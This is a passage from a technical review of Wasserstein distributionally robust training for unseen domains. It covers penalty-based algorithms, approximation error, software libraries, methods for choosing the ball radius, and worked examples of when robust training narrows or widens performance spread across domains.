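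The penalty falls mostly on images the classifier is unsure about or gets wrong. With two classes and the logarithmic loss, g is (1 − p) times the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the final layer, where p is the probability of the correct label. The penalty for an image with p = 0.5 is therefore 25 times that for an image with p = 0.9.

### A fixed price for neural networks

For deep networks, Sinha and colleagues consider the problem with a prescribed radius intractable. They fix γ in advance instead. The term γr² is then a constant, so training only has to minimise the average robust loss:

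$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

Each update begins with a training point drawn at random. Gradient ascent, run for 15 steps in the experiments, moves the point toward a maximum of the loss minus γ times the transport cost. The algorithm then takes a normal descent step on the weights, using the gradient of the ordinary loss at the point where the ascent ended. Changing the weights also shifts the maximizing point, but the gradient needs no extra term for this because, at a maximum, a slight shift of the point leaves the penalized loss unchanged to first order.

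The ascent reliably finds the maximum if there is only one peak. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most H per unit of distance, which limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards. Half the squared distance has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so subtracting γ times this term makes the whole expression curve downwards if γ > H, which leaves a single peak. The full squared distance has a curvature of 2, so γ only has to exceed H/2. In the regression example, H is 2‖θ‖² = 8, so the condition is γ > 4, the same threshold above which the robust loss was finite.

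The common ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero. Networks that use it have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite H exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and they recommend smooth activations instead. In their MNIST experiment with a smooth network, γ was about 0.37 and the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

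A smaller γ corresponds to a larger ball, and for large balls they describe their method as a heuristic, like other forms of adversarial training. It also did worse than those methods against large perturbations. This seriously limits its use on unseen domains, because the theory covers small shifts and a change of camera or drawing style is usually a large one.

For any given weights and a fixed γ, γr² plus the average robust loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss at every radius r. In the regression example with γ = 24, the bound is exact at r = 0.1, but at r = 0.2 it is 2.16, while the true worst case is 1.96. The tightness of the bound at a given radius depends on both the trained model and γ. A bound for a ball around the true source distribution needs an additional term for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for practical use in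 security-critical applications, and they omit it when they plot the bound against measured losses.

### Augmenting the data in rounds

Volpi and colleagues combine the fixed-penalty method with their feature-space distance, and they keep the moved images as new training data instead of discarding them after one update. Their algorithm has the following steps.

1. Start with n labelled source images and initial weights.
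2. Begin a round with T_min ordinary descent steps on images drawn at random from the current dataset. In the digit experiment T_min is 100, with 32 images per step and a step size of 0.0001.
3. Draw n images from the current dataset and copy each one.
4. Change the pixels of each copy by T_max steps of gradient ascent. Each step adds η times the pixel gradient of ℓ(θ; (x, y)) − γc_θ, where c_θ is the feature cost of the change from the image drawn in step 3. For digits T_max is 15 and η is 1.
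5. Add the changed copies to the dataset with their original labels, and keep all the older images.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until K rounds are complete.
7. Train the network on the enlarged dataset with ordinary descent steps.

Two rounds expand the 10,000 source digits to 30,000 images. Volpi and colleagues raised T_min to 500, T_max to 50 and η to 2 for the harder task of labelling the pixels of street scenes. The algorithm improved accuracy on three of the four unseen digit collections.

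The stored images do not all lie in one ball around the source. Step 3 can draw an image that was already moved in an earlier round, and the cost then covers only the new move. Because the cost is half the squared distance, two equal moves in the same direction leave an image at four times the cost of either move, measured from its original. This is partly deliberate, since Volpi and colleagues aim to solve the problem for a small radius at a time. But the features also change between rounds, so costs from different rounds are not on the same scale.

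The final training step also differs from the min-max problem because it minimises the average loss over original and moved images. In the two-round example, the source images keep a third of the weight. The moved images were hard for earlier versions of the network, so by the end of training, other shifts of the same size may increase the loss more.

Volpi and colleagues justify the descent steps by equating the gradient of the robust loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss at the moved image. This is correct if the transport cost does not depend on the weights, as in the work of Sinha and colleagues. But a feature cost depends on the weights of every layer that produces the features, so the true gradient contains another term, −γ times the gradient of the cost. The two gradients are equal only for the final layer. Volpi and colleagues call the iterative procedure heuristic.

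### What approximation does to the guarantee

The upper bound from the dual requires the true maximum for each training point. Gradient ascent finds a value at or below that maximum, so the computed robust loss may be too low. In the regression example with one input, a training point with an error of 1 has a true robust loss of 1.2 at γ = 24. A single ascent step with a step size of 0.01 moves the input by 0.04 and gives only 1.128. Adding the budget term of 0.24 gives an apparent upper bound of 1.368, but a distribution in the ball has a loss of 1.44.

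In this example, taking more steps solves the problem, and after 15 steps the error is less than a millionth. For a network whose inner problem has several peaks, more steps may only bring the ascent closer to the top of a lower peak. The resulting estimate of robustness then has an unknown error and tends to be too high.

The moved points still form an actual distribution, so their average loss is a lower bound on the worst case for any radius that covers the moves. If this average is high, the model is fragile, but the model may be fragile even if the average is low, because the search can miss the worst shift.

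### Computing time and software

Where an exact formula exists, as in linear regression, robust training is ordinary training with a penalty and takes little extra computation. For neural networks, Sinha and colleagues report that their method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. The augmentation algorithm does its extra work mostly at the end of each round. For the digits, 15 ascent steps on 10,000 copies require 150,000 image gradients per round, the same number as 15 passes over the source data. The enlarged dataset also makes each later pass longer.

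*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library with 14 kinds of distributionally robust training, including training with Wasserstein balls. The library solves linear and kernel models exactly or nearly exactly, but offers only approximate methods for neural networks. Even the simpler models benefit from faster formulations. On 10,000 samples, a Wasserstein variant that tolerates outliers took 9,977 seconds in the paper's baseline implementation and 141 seconds in the library. The paper's formula for the distance includes κ times the change in the label, so κ = 0 would let labels change without adding to the distance, but the accompanying text says that κ = 0 forbids label changes. Users should check which the library implements.

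A second library, from Vincent, Azizian and colleagues (2024), in *skwdro*, wraps the loss of an existing PyTorch model with a few changed lines of code. The user sets the radius, and the program optimises γ together with the weights. To avoid a separate ascent for each point, the library replaces the robust loss with a smooth version:

$$\varepsilon\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(z_i,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z_i,z)}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big].$$

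This formula averages over random points around zᵢ, with a spread of σ, and the exponential gives most of the weight to the points with the highest loss after subtracting the transport cost. A smaller ε brings the average closer to the true maximum but makes the gradients noisier. The library counters the noise by shifting the random points toward higher loss, and it can set σ and ε automatically.

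At any given γ, the smooth version is also too low, because an average of this kind can't exceed the maximum. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the robust loss in the regression example comes out at 1.177 instead of 1.2. The program estimates the average from a finite number of random points, which lowers the result further on average, since the logarithm of a noisy average tends to be too small. Vincent and colleagues bound this sampling bias, so the user has some control over it.

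## Choosing the radius

The radius has to cover both sampling error and the distance to a new domain. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses one radius for both and promises protection "whenever the true test distribution belongs to" the ball of that radius. But of the two, only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

### Sampling error

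The classical approach makes the ball large enough to contain the true source distribution with high probability. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, writes out the radius for order 1. If β is the accepted chance of failure, n the sample size and d the number of dimensions of the data, then

$$r=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(2,d)} .$$

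The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension d and on how heavy the distribution's tails are, and the formula applies once n is large enough that r ≤ 1. Without the constants, the radius shrinks as n^(−1/max(2, d)). For 10,000 records of ten measurements each, this is about 0.40, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many records. For 32 × 32-pixel colour images, it is 0.997 with 10,000 images and 0.996 with a million.

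A loss guarantee can hold even if the true distribution lies outside the ball, because it only requires the worst-case loss in the ball to be at least as high as the true expected loss. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, Guo set the radius by the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original sample. By an approximate measure of distance, the ball never contained the true distribution, but the loss guarantee held every time.

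A rough calculation shows why a much smaller radius can be enough. For one fixed model, the average loss on the sample typically differs from the true expected loss by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. An order-2 ball of small radius r adds about rG to the average loss, where G is the root mean square slope of the loss. To cover twice the typical error, r must be 2σ/(G√n), a formula that does not include the dimension. If σ = 1, G = 4 and n = 10,000, this radius is 0.005.

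Training means choosing among many models, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove that the root-n rate still holds under this requirement for order 2 and smooth losses. With constants again omitted, the radius for 10,000 records is 0.01 in any dimension.

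*Universal Generalization Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the result to any continuous loss and transport cost, which includes ReLU networks. Its radius is in units of transport cost, so for a squared distance it is r². Ignoring constants, the 1/√n rate gives an r² of 0.01 for 10,000 records, or an r of 0.1. The paper's constants also depend on the class of models, so none of these figures can be used directly as the radius in a program.

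Both papers also give an upper limit on the radius. Beyond a critical radius, the ball includes a distribution with all its mass at the point where some model's loss is highest. That model's worst-case loss then equals its maximum loss, regardless of the data. The guarantees hold for radii up to roughly half the critical radius.

Within that limit, the radius does not have to vanish as n grows, so the guarantee can extend to new domains. Let r_n be the radius needed to cover sampling error. Azizian and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss in a ball of radius r around the sample is an upper bound on the loss in every domain within √(r(r − r_n)) of the source. If r_n is 0.01, a radius of 0.305 covers all domains within 0.3. Using the triangle inequality with the classical sampling radius of 0.40 would require a radius of 0.70. Under the newer theory, almost all of the radius covers the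 shift between domains, so collecting more source data barely reduces it.

### The distance to a new domain

The bound of Li and colleagues on the excess loss in a new domain, written out in full, has two terms that depend on the radius and two that do not. The excess loss is the model's loss there minus J_T, the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach there. J_S is the corresponding lowest loss in the source, and D is the order-1 distance between the two domains. With high probability,

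$$\text{excess loss}\ \le\ L\max(0,\,D-r)+\Lambda_r+(J_S-J_T)+\text{statistical error}.$$

The first term is L times the distance from the ball to the new domain. For order 1, this distance is D − r when r ≤ D, because replacing a share r/D of the source with data from the new domain gives a mixture at distance r from the source and D − r from the new domain.

The price of robustness, Λ_r, is the source-optimal model's extra loss in the worst case. A modeller can estimate Λ_r from source data using the dual.

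The gap between environments, J_S − J_T, is negative if the new domain is harder than the source. A harder domain lowers the bound because the bound is on excess loss, which leaves out J_T, the loss that no model could avoid in the new domain. Adding J_T to both sides shows that the loss itself is at most J_S plus the other three terms. The choice of radius does not change J_S or J_T.

The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, one part of the error is about 0.03. Another part grows with the complexity of the model class. The theorem assumes that the data and losses are bounded.

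Suppose L = 1, the new domain is 0.3 away, and the robustness penalty is 0.4 per unit of radius. The two terms that depend on the radius are then as follows.

| Radius r | Distance left uncovered | Price of robustness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The bound is lowest when the ball just reaches the new domain, and at radii of 0.75 or more it is no better than the bound for ordinary training. A penalty that varies with the radius leads to a similar answer. Under order 1, Λ_r is concave in r, so the bound is lowest either at r = 0, which is ordinary training, or at r = D, where the ball just reaches the new domain.

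In practice the modeller does not know D. In the example, each unit of radius adds 0.4 to the bound and each unit of uncovered distance adds 1, so the bound rises by 0.6 for each unit the radius falls short of D and by 0.4 for each unit it exceeds D. If the modeller can put probabilities on D, the radius with the lowest expected bound is the one with a 60% chance of reaching the new domain. If each unit of radius added 0.9 instead, the best radius would have only a 10% chance of reaching it, so a small ball can give the lowest expected bound even when a large shift is likely.

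The discussion above concerns an upper bound on the loss. In the toy problem with loss |1 − θz|, the actual loss in the new domain is the same at every radius below 1.

### Knowing the size or the direction of the shift

Li and colleagues compare Wasserstein DRO with robust satisficing, which replaces the radius with a target loss. The modeller sets the target at ε above the minimum training loss. The method finds the model whose loss rises above the target most slowly with distance from the training data. If k is this rate, the bound on the excess loss contains kD + ε instead of the two terms that depend on r. The rate k is never more than L.

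In the toy problem, robust satisficing with ε = 0.2 gives θ = 0.8. Its loss at z = 1.5 is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for both ordinary training and Wasserstein DRO with a radius below 1. At z = 0.5, its loss is 0.6 and theirs is 0.5, so which method is better depends on the direction of the shift.

If the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the theory favours Wasserstein DRO. Setting r = D removes the first term. Robust satisficing with a target based on the same information has about the same penalty but keeps the term kD. If the modeller knows the direction but badly underestimates the size (by at least half when k = 0.5 and L = 1), the theory favours robust satisficing. If the guess is correct or too high, the bounds don't establish which method is better.

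Li and colleagues tested these predictions on the problem of how much to order of two products, with shortage costs of 3 and 5 per unit and a cost of 1 per unsold unit. They considered only bell-shaped demand with a shifted mean, because optimizing over the full order-1 Wasserstein ball would have given the ordinary solution.

With the size of the shift known, the comparison covered 500 random directions for each size. Overall, Wasserstein DRO had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training and deteriorated as the shift grew. The advantage of Wasserstein DRO over ordinary training also grew with the shift, but not in every direction. A larger radius means ordering more of the second product, whose shortages are costly, so it helps when demand for that product rises and can hurt when demand rises mainly for the other.

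When the direction of the shift was known, the true shift was 16 and the assumed shift ranged from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods beat ordinary training if the shift was greatly underestimated, and robust satisficing could do better than Wasserstein DRO. Wasserstein DRO did better if the shift was overestimated, though its losses rose again when the assumed shift became very large. When demand rose mainly for the first product, a small radius gave results close to those of ordinary training, and a very large radius made them worse.

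A second study, of stock for ten shops, shows that the damage from too large a radius depends on prices. Emergency orders cost 30 per unit, and demand rose by more than the source data suggested. When advance orders cost 5 per unit, Wasserstein DRO with an overestimated shift filled the shops with stock and cost much more than either alternative. When they cost 20 per unit, it ordered less in advance and could cost less than robust satisficing.

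In these simulations, the balls closely match the shifts because the true demand always belongs to the family that the method covers. The match is not this close for a change of camera or hospital. Still, the simulations support the idea that a radius is easier to choose well when the modeller has some idea of the size of the shift.

### Validation on source data

Most modellers choose the radius as they choose other settings, by training with several values and comparing results on held-out data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered which data to hold out in their 2020 paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, nine training methods and three rules for selecting a model. The nine methods include group DRO, but none uses a Wasserstein ball.

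| Rule | Data that decide | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Held-out examples from every source domain, pooled | The new domain resembles the sources |
| Leave one domain out | Each source domain in turn, after training on the others | Sources and new domain are random draws from one population of domains |
| Test-domain validation | Examples from the new domain | The modeller can obtain such examples |

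Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that model selection is itself a learning problem and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Differences in tuning can also be mistaken for differences between methods. They tuned ordinary training carefully, with standard image augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work used, and it reached an average accuracy of 85.7% on PACS. The best earlier result they list is 84.5%.

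Pooled source validation is the easiest rule to apply, but it tends to select a small radius. The ordinary model has the lowest loss on the training sample and, with plenty of data, close to the lowest on fresh source data. A robust model trades some source performance for performance on shifted data, but validation measures only the source performance.

In the regression example, suppose the new domain has a noisier sensor, which adds independent noise with variance 0.36 to the input and leaves the label unchanged. This domain lies in the order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.6 around the source.

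| Radius r | Weight | Mean squared error in the source | Mean squared error with the noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 2.31 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.13 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Source validation picks r = 0, but 0.6 would be the best of the four radii for the new domain. With a small training sample, source validation may pick a positive radius because the penalty reduces overfitting. That radius is suited to sampling error and will shrink as the sample grows.

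Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, face a related difficulty within a single domain. They want a decision for one new case, such as next week's demand given current web searches, but have no sample of outcomes for that case, so the usual ways of tuning the radius may miss the best value. In their experiments, selection rules designed for this setting led to better decisions than the usual ones.

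### The mean-variance frontier

Validation can also miss a benefit of robustness because it measures only the average. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, recommend also checking the variance. They maximise a reward rather than minimise a loss, and their worst case reweights the training points, with a penalty of 1/δ per unit of divergence. A larger δ means more robustness, and δ = 0 is ordinary training. For small δ, the robust objective is approximately the mean reward minus a term proportional to δ times the variance of the reward.

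They prove that a little robustness reduces the variance of the reward on fresh data in proportion to δ, while the bias it introduces lowers the mean only in proportion to δ². Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the variance reduction ten times smaller and this loss of mean a hundred times smaller. Another effect, proportional to δ/n, can raise or lower the mean, which explains why robust solutions sometimes have a slightly higher mean than ordinary ones.

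The frontier is a plot of the mean against the variance for a range of values of δ. Gotoh and colleagues estimate it from the training sample.

1. Draw n points from the sample with replacement.
2. Solve the robust problem on the drawn points for each δ on a grid.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each solution's reward on the original sample.
4. Repeat many times and average the means and the variances for each δ.
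5. Add to each average variance the variance of the means between repetitions.

The modeller picks a radius δ beyond which more robustness would lower mean performance a lot but reduce its variance only a little. On breast cancer data, δ = 0.2 improved the mean log-likelihood by 1.1% and reduced its variance by about 33%. With δ = 0.4, the mean was roughly the same as with ordinary training, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

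For a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of data, choosing δ by the mean alone would have given δ = 0, but δ = 3 reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. Gotoh and colleagues considered values from 2 to 5 reasonable. Sets that contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence corresponded to δ = 55, 58 and 63, where additional robustness lowers the mean a lot and reduces the variance little. In three later periods of 50 months, more robustness again lowered both the mean and the variance.

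The result has limited relevance to Wasserstein training on unseen domains. It requires concave rewards, which neural networks do not have, and it applies to small δ and large samples. The penalty also reweights existing points instead of moving them. Most importantly, the variance here includes differences between individual examples and between resampled training sets, but not between domains. A frontier for unseen domains would have to plot the mean against the spread over held-out domains.

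### Using other domains as a guide

With several source domains, the modeller can simulate an unseen domain by holding one out. Under DomainBed's second rule, the modeller trains one model per source for each candidate radius, leaving that source out of training and testing on it. The modeller then chooses the radius with the best average performance on the left-out sources and uses it to train the final model on all of them. If one source had the noisy sensor from the regression example, testing on that source would favour a larger radius.

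The procedure takes a lot of computation, and the radius it selects can be unreliable. On PACS the average covers only three source styles, so one unusual style can determine the radius. Each run also trains on fewer domains than the final model, which may make a larger radius look necessary. Because the procedure maximises average accuracy, it can select a radius that gives much lower accuracy on one domain than on the others. It also needs at least two source domains, so it can't be used in the digit experiment, which has only one.

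A simpler method is to choose the radius from the distances between sources. Suppose a modeller centres the ball on one hospital and finds that three others lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a new hospital is as likely as any of those three to be the farthest from the centre, a ball of radius 0.4 has at least a 75% chance of including it.

Guo develops this idea into a form of conformal calibration. A model predicts the required radius for each task from features such as sample size and volatility. The procedure then measures how far these predictions fall short on held-out past tasks, and uses a high quantile of the errors as a safety margin for the next task. For 95% coverage it needs at least 19 held-out tasks, because with fewer the margin is infinite. Few collections of hospitals or image styles are that large.

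The guarantee also depends on the new task resembling the old ones. Guo tested it on 4,000 simulated tasks with a target of 95%. A ball centred on a conditional prediction model contained the true distribution in 94.7% of familiar tasks, 91.0% and 76.2% of tasks in two unfamiliar regions, and 19.4% of tasks when the prediction model had the wrong form. A ball centred on the plain sample contained it in about 95% of tasks in the first three conditions and 68.9% in the last.

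Better coverage did not improve decisions. In the portfolio problems, calibration raised coverage from 80.9% to 95.3% but left the average shortfall from the best possible decision unchanged. In a one-product ordering problem, average radii from 10 to 27 all led to the same decisions, because the order-1 Wasserstein penalty was the same for every order quantity.

The distances are also hard to measure. Even two samples from the same domain are some distance apart, and in high dimensions this distance shrinks as slowly as the classical radius as the samples grow. A modeller should therefore compare the distance between two hospitals with the distance between two random halves of one hospital's records, using samples of equal size. Fast approximations add further error. In ten cases where Guo could check the approximation against an exact calculation, it was off by 25% on average.

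### A small sample from the new domain

Even a few labelled examples from the new domain provide direct evidence about the radius, although the domain is then no longer strictly unseen. DomainBed's third rule selects the model with the highest accuracy on such examples. To keep this from becoming training on the test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each method 20 queries, one per choice of settings, and forbid stopping a run early based on test accuracy. They do not accept the results as a valid benchmark for unseen domains. A comparison is unfair if a robust method chooses its radius this way while ordinary training tunes its settings on source data alone.

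A user who has such a sample is limited mainly by its size. With 100 labelled images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 4.9 points. If the sampling errors of 20 equally good models were independent, the top scorer would look about 9 points better than it is. The models share test images, so the overestimate is smaller, but a lead of two or three points is still weak evidence for choosing one radius over another.

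Unlabelled examples let the modeller estimate how far the inputs have moved. This distance is only a lower limit on the full distance, because the labels may have changed too.

If data keep arriving, the radius can be adjusted over time. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 time points with an abrupt change, Guo compared a fixed calibration with an adaptive one that enlarges the radius after failures and reduces it when conditions settle. The Wasserstein ball contained the true distribution at 59.3% of the time points with the fixed calibration and at 94.9% with the adaptive one. The adaptive calibration needed 123 observations to recover from the change, so it offers little protection in the first days at a new hospital.

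### A fixed γ is not a fixed radius

Neural-network methods usually fix the penalty parameter γ and leave the radius implicit. The dual makes it possible to recover the radius. At the best γ for a given r, the average squared distance that the training points move equals r². For given weights, the radius that corresponds to γ is therefore the root mean square distance of the moves. In the regression example, a point with error e moves by ‖θ‖|e|/(γ − ‖θ‖²), so with mean squared error M

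$$r=\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt{M}}{\gamma-\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

With γ = 24 and M = 1, the radius is 2/20 = 0.1 if the weights have norm 2, and 1/23 ≈ 0.043 if they have norm 1. The same γ therefore guards the norm-2 model against shifts more than twice as large as it does the norm-1 model.

The implied radius also changes during training. If the single weight in the example starts at zero, inputs don't affect the loss, so no point moves and the radius is zero. With γ = 24, the radius is about 0.061 at a weight of 1, where the mean squared error is 2, and 0.094 at the final weight of about 1.91.

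For a neural network, the modeller can estimate the radius as the root mean square distance that the ascent steps move the training points. To hold the radius at a chosen value, the program raises γ when this estimate is too large and lowers it when it is too small. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the ascent is carried out, since stopping early moves the points the wrong distance.

Values of γ from different papers need conversion before they can be compared. Azizian and colleagues use half the squared distance as the transport cost, so γ = 24 here corresponds to a multiplier of 48 in their work. No fixed conversion exists for a feature distance, because the scale of the features depends on the network.

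Volpi and colleagues train several networks with different values of γ instead of choosing one. For each test image, they use the answer of the most confident network. This needs no data from the new domain, but it multiplies the training time by the number of networks. It also assumes that confidence indicates accuracy, which nobody has checked in the new domain. If one network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.7 and another gives a wrong digit 0.95, the ensemble returns the wrong digit.

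## When guarding against the worst case narrows the spread

A model whose loss changes slowly as data points move cannot have very different losses in two nearby domains. Robust training favours such models, which is the main reason to expect more even performance across unseen domains. However, this argument only gives an upper bound on the spread, and the actual spread can rise even when the bound falls.

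### The ceiling

Suppose a model's loss has Lipschitz constant L. Let Q be any domain in the order-1 ball of radius r around the training sample P̂, and let π be a transport plan from P̂ to Q that moves each training point Z to Z′. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(\theta;Z')-\ell(\theta;Z)]\big|\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\lVert Z'-Z\rVert .$$

For the transport plan with the smallest average distance, the average distance on the right is at most r. If m is the average training loss, the expected loss in every domain in the ball therefore lies between m − Lr and m + Lr, so two domains can differ by at most 2Lr. The standard deviation of expected loss across any set of these domains is at most Lr, because the mean squared deviation from the set's own average is never larger than the mean squared deviation from m. If the standard deviation is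 calculated by dividing by the number of domains minus one, it can be slightly larger, up to 1.15Lr for four domains. An order-2 ball of the same radius lies inside the order-1 ball, so the same bounds apply to it.

If losses cannot be negative and the training loss is zero, every domain's loss lies between 0 and Lr, so the standard deviation across domains is at most Lr/2.

For some models, robust training provably never raises the ceiling on the standard deviation. With a linear classifier, fixed labels and the logistic loss, the order-1 worst-case loss is exactly m + rL, where m is the average training loss and rL is the ceiling. Let m₀ and L₀ be the values for the ordinary model, and m₁ and L₁ those for the robust model. The robust model minimises the worst-case loss, so m₁ + rL₁ ≤ m₀ + rL₀. The ordinary model minimises the training loss, so m₀ ≤ m₁. Together these imply L₁ ≤ L₀. For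 example, if r = 0.2 and robust training reduces L from 4 to 1.5, the ceiling falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

For regression, *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) lets labels change as well as inputs, and counts a unit change in either as the same distance. For the absolute error, L is then the larger of ‖θ‖ and 1, because changing a label by one unit can change the error by one unit whatever the weights are. Shrinking the weights therefore can't bring the ceiling below r. For neural networks, m + rL is usually only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training can reduce the worst case without reducing L.

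### A falling ceiling and a wider spread

The toy problem of Li and colleagues shows how little the ceiling predicts. The loss is |1 − θz|, with θ between 0 and 1, and all source data are at z = 1. The source loss is 1 − θ and the steepest slope is θ, so the worst-case loss in an order-1 ball is

$$1-\theta+r\theta=1-(1-r)\theta .$$

For r below 1, the worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 1, the ordinary model. For r above 1, it is smallest at θ = 0, a model that ignores its input. At r = 1, every θ has a worst-case loss of 1.

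Suppose there are three domains, at z = 0.7, 1 and 1.3. The ceiling in the table is L times the largest distance from the source, which is 0.3.

| θ | Loss at 0.7 | Loss at 1 | Loss at 1.3 | Average loss | Standard deviation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
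| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Wasserstein training picks the first row until the radius exceeds 1, then the last row. The last row has no spread, but only because every domain gets worse. Even the two domains where the ordinary model does worst go from a loss of 0.3 to 1, so nobody in any of the three domains has a reason to prefer the model with equal losses.

The rows in between show that spread and slope can move in opposite directions. Reducing θ from 1 to 0.8 lowers the ceiling by a fifth but raises the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.16. As θ decreases, the standard deviation first falls to about 0.11 near θ = 0.9, then climbs to a peak of 0.19 near θ = 0.77. It doesn't drop below 0.14 again until θ is less than about 0.58, and by then the average loss has more than doubled.

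Robust training can also narrow the spread while helping the worst domain. In the earlier regression example, the robust weight of 1.25 lowered the squared error with the noisy sensor from 2.44 to 2.13 and narrowed the gap to the source from 1.44 to 0.56. Almost two thirds of the narrowing came from higher error on the source, and the average error over the two domains rose from 1.72 to 1.84. Reporting the standard deviation without the average and worst-domain errors would hide this trade-off.

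### Conditions for a narrower spread

The ceiling Lr covers only domains inside the ball. For a domain at distance D from the training sample, the same proof limits the change in loss to LD, which may be too loose to be useful. In the earlier example of digits with blue backgrounds, half the squared pixel distance was 400, so each image moved by √800, or about 28. Random guessing among ten digits gives a logarithmic loss of 2.3, and L would have to be about 0.08 for LD to be even that low.

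A network that flat could not classify digits well. Adding the bar of 20 white pixels that makes a 1 look like a 7 moves the image by only about 7.7 in pixel distance. With L = 0.08, the probability of "1" after adding the bar must be at least 0.53 times its previous value, so the network can't give the correct digit a probability above about 0.65 for both images. The domains are much farther apart in pixel distance than the classes, so a model flat enough to guarantee similar losses across domains would confuse the classes.

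The transport cost must also allow the shifts that occur. If it holds labels fixed, the argument gives no upper bound for a domain with different class proportions. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9 has L = 0, because its loss does not change when inputs move. But its expected loss is 0.33 in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill and 1.20 in one where half are ill. With a feature distance, L can also fall just because the features have grown, which does not make the losses more even.

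The relation between inputs and labels must also stay the same. In the regression example, the label in the source is twice the input, plus noise. Suppose two new domains have the same input and noise distributions as the source, but the label is the input plus noise in one and three times the input, plus noise, in the other.

| Relation of label to input | Squared error, ordinary weight of 2 | Squared error, robust weight of 1.25 |
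|---|---|---|
| One times the input | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Twice the input (source) | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Three times the input | 2.00 | 4.06 |
| Standard deviation across domains | 0.47 | 1.31 |

The same robust weight that narrowed the gap for the noisy sensor now nearly triples the spread and doubles the error in the worst domain. Robust training shrinks the weight towards zero, which helps if the relation is weaker in the new domain and hurts if it is stronger. With fixed labels, no radius would have included either new domain, because their label variances differ from the source's.

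Even when the relation is stable and the domains are inside the ball, the effect depends on whether real shifts resemble the ones training guards against. Suppose two sensors measure a quantity s, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 2s. The first sensor is exact, and the second is off by 0.01 in either direction at random. With absolute error as the loss, ordinary training puts a weight of 2 on the first sensor and 0 on the second, and its loss is zero.

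With fixed labels and an order-1 ball of radius 0.1, robust training minimises the average error plus 0.1‖θ‖. Two moderate weights have a smaller norm than one large weight, so the resulting weights are about 1.06 and 0.93. The norm falls from 2 to 1.41, and the upper bound on the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The table compares the two models across three domains, in which one sensor reads 0.1 too low, correctly, or 0.1 too high.

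| Sensor that drifts | Ordinary model: losses | Standard deviation | Robust model: losses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20, 0, 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.106, 0.009, 0.106 | 0.046 |
| Second | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.093, 0.009, 0.093 | 0.039 |

Robust training halves the spread if the first sensor drifts, but creates a spread where there was none if the second drifts. All of these domains are inside the ball, and the source data contain no information about which sensor will drift.

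The worst case may also be a shift that no real domain would produce. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, argue that ordinary Wasserstein balls contain many unrealistic distributions. High-dimensional data tend to lie near a lower-dimensional surface, but Euclidean distance allows straight-line moves that can leave that surface. The resulting distributions violate the true relation between input and label, so they are likely to have high losses and become the worst case, which pulls the model away from that relation. Li and colleagues observe that real shifts often do not follow the worst-case direction, so a larger ball can hurt the model without adding useful protection.

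### What each uncertainty set penalises

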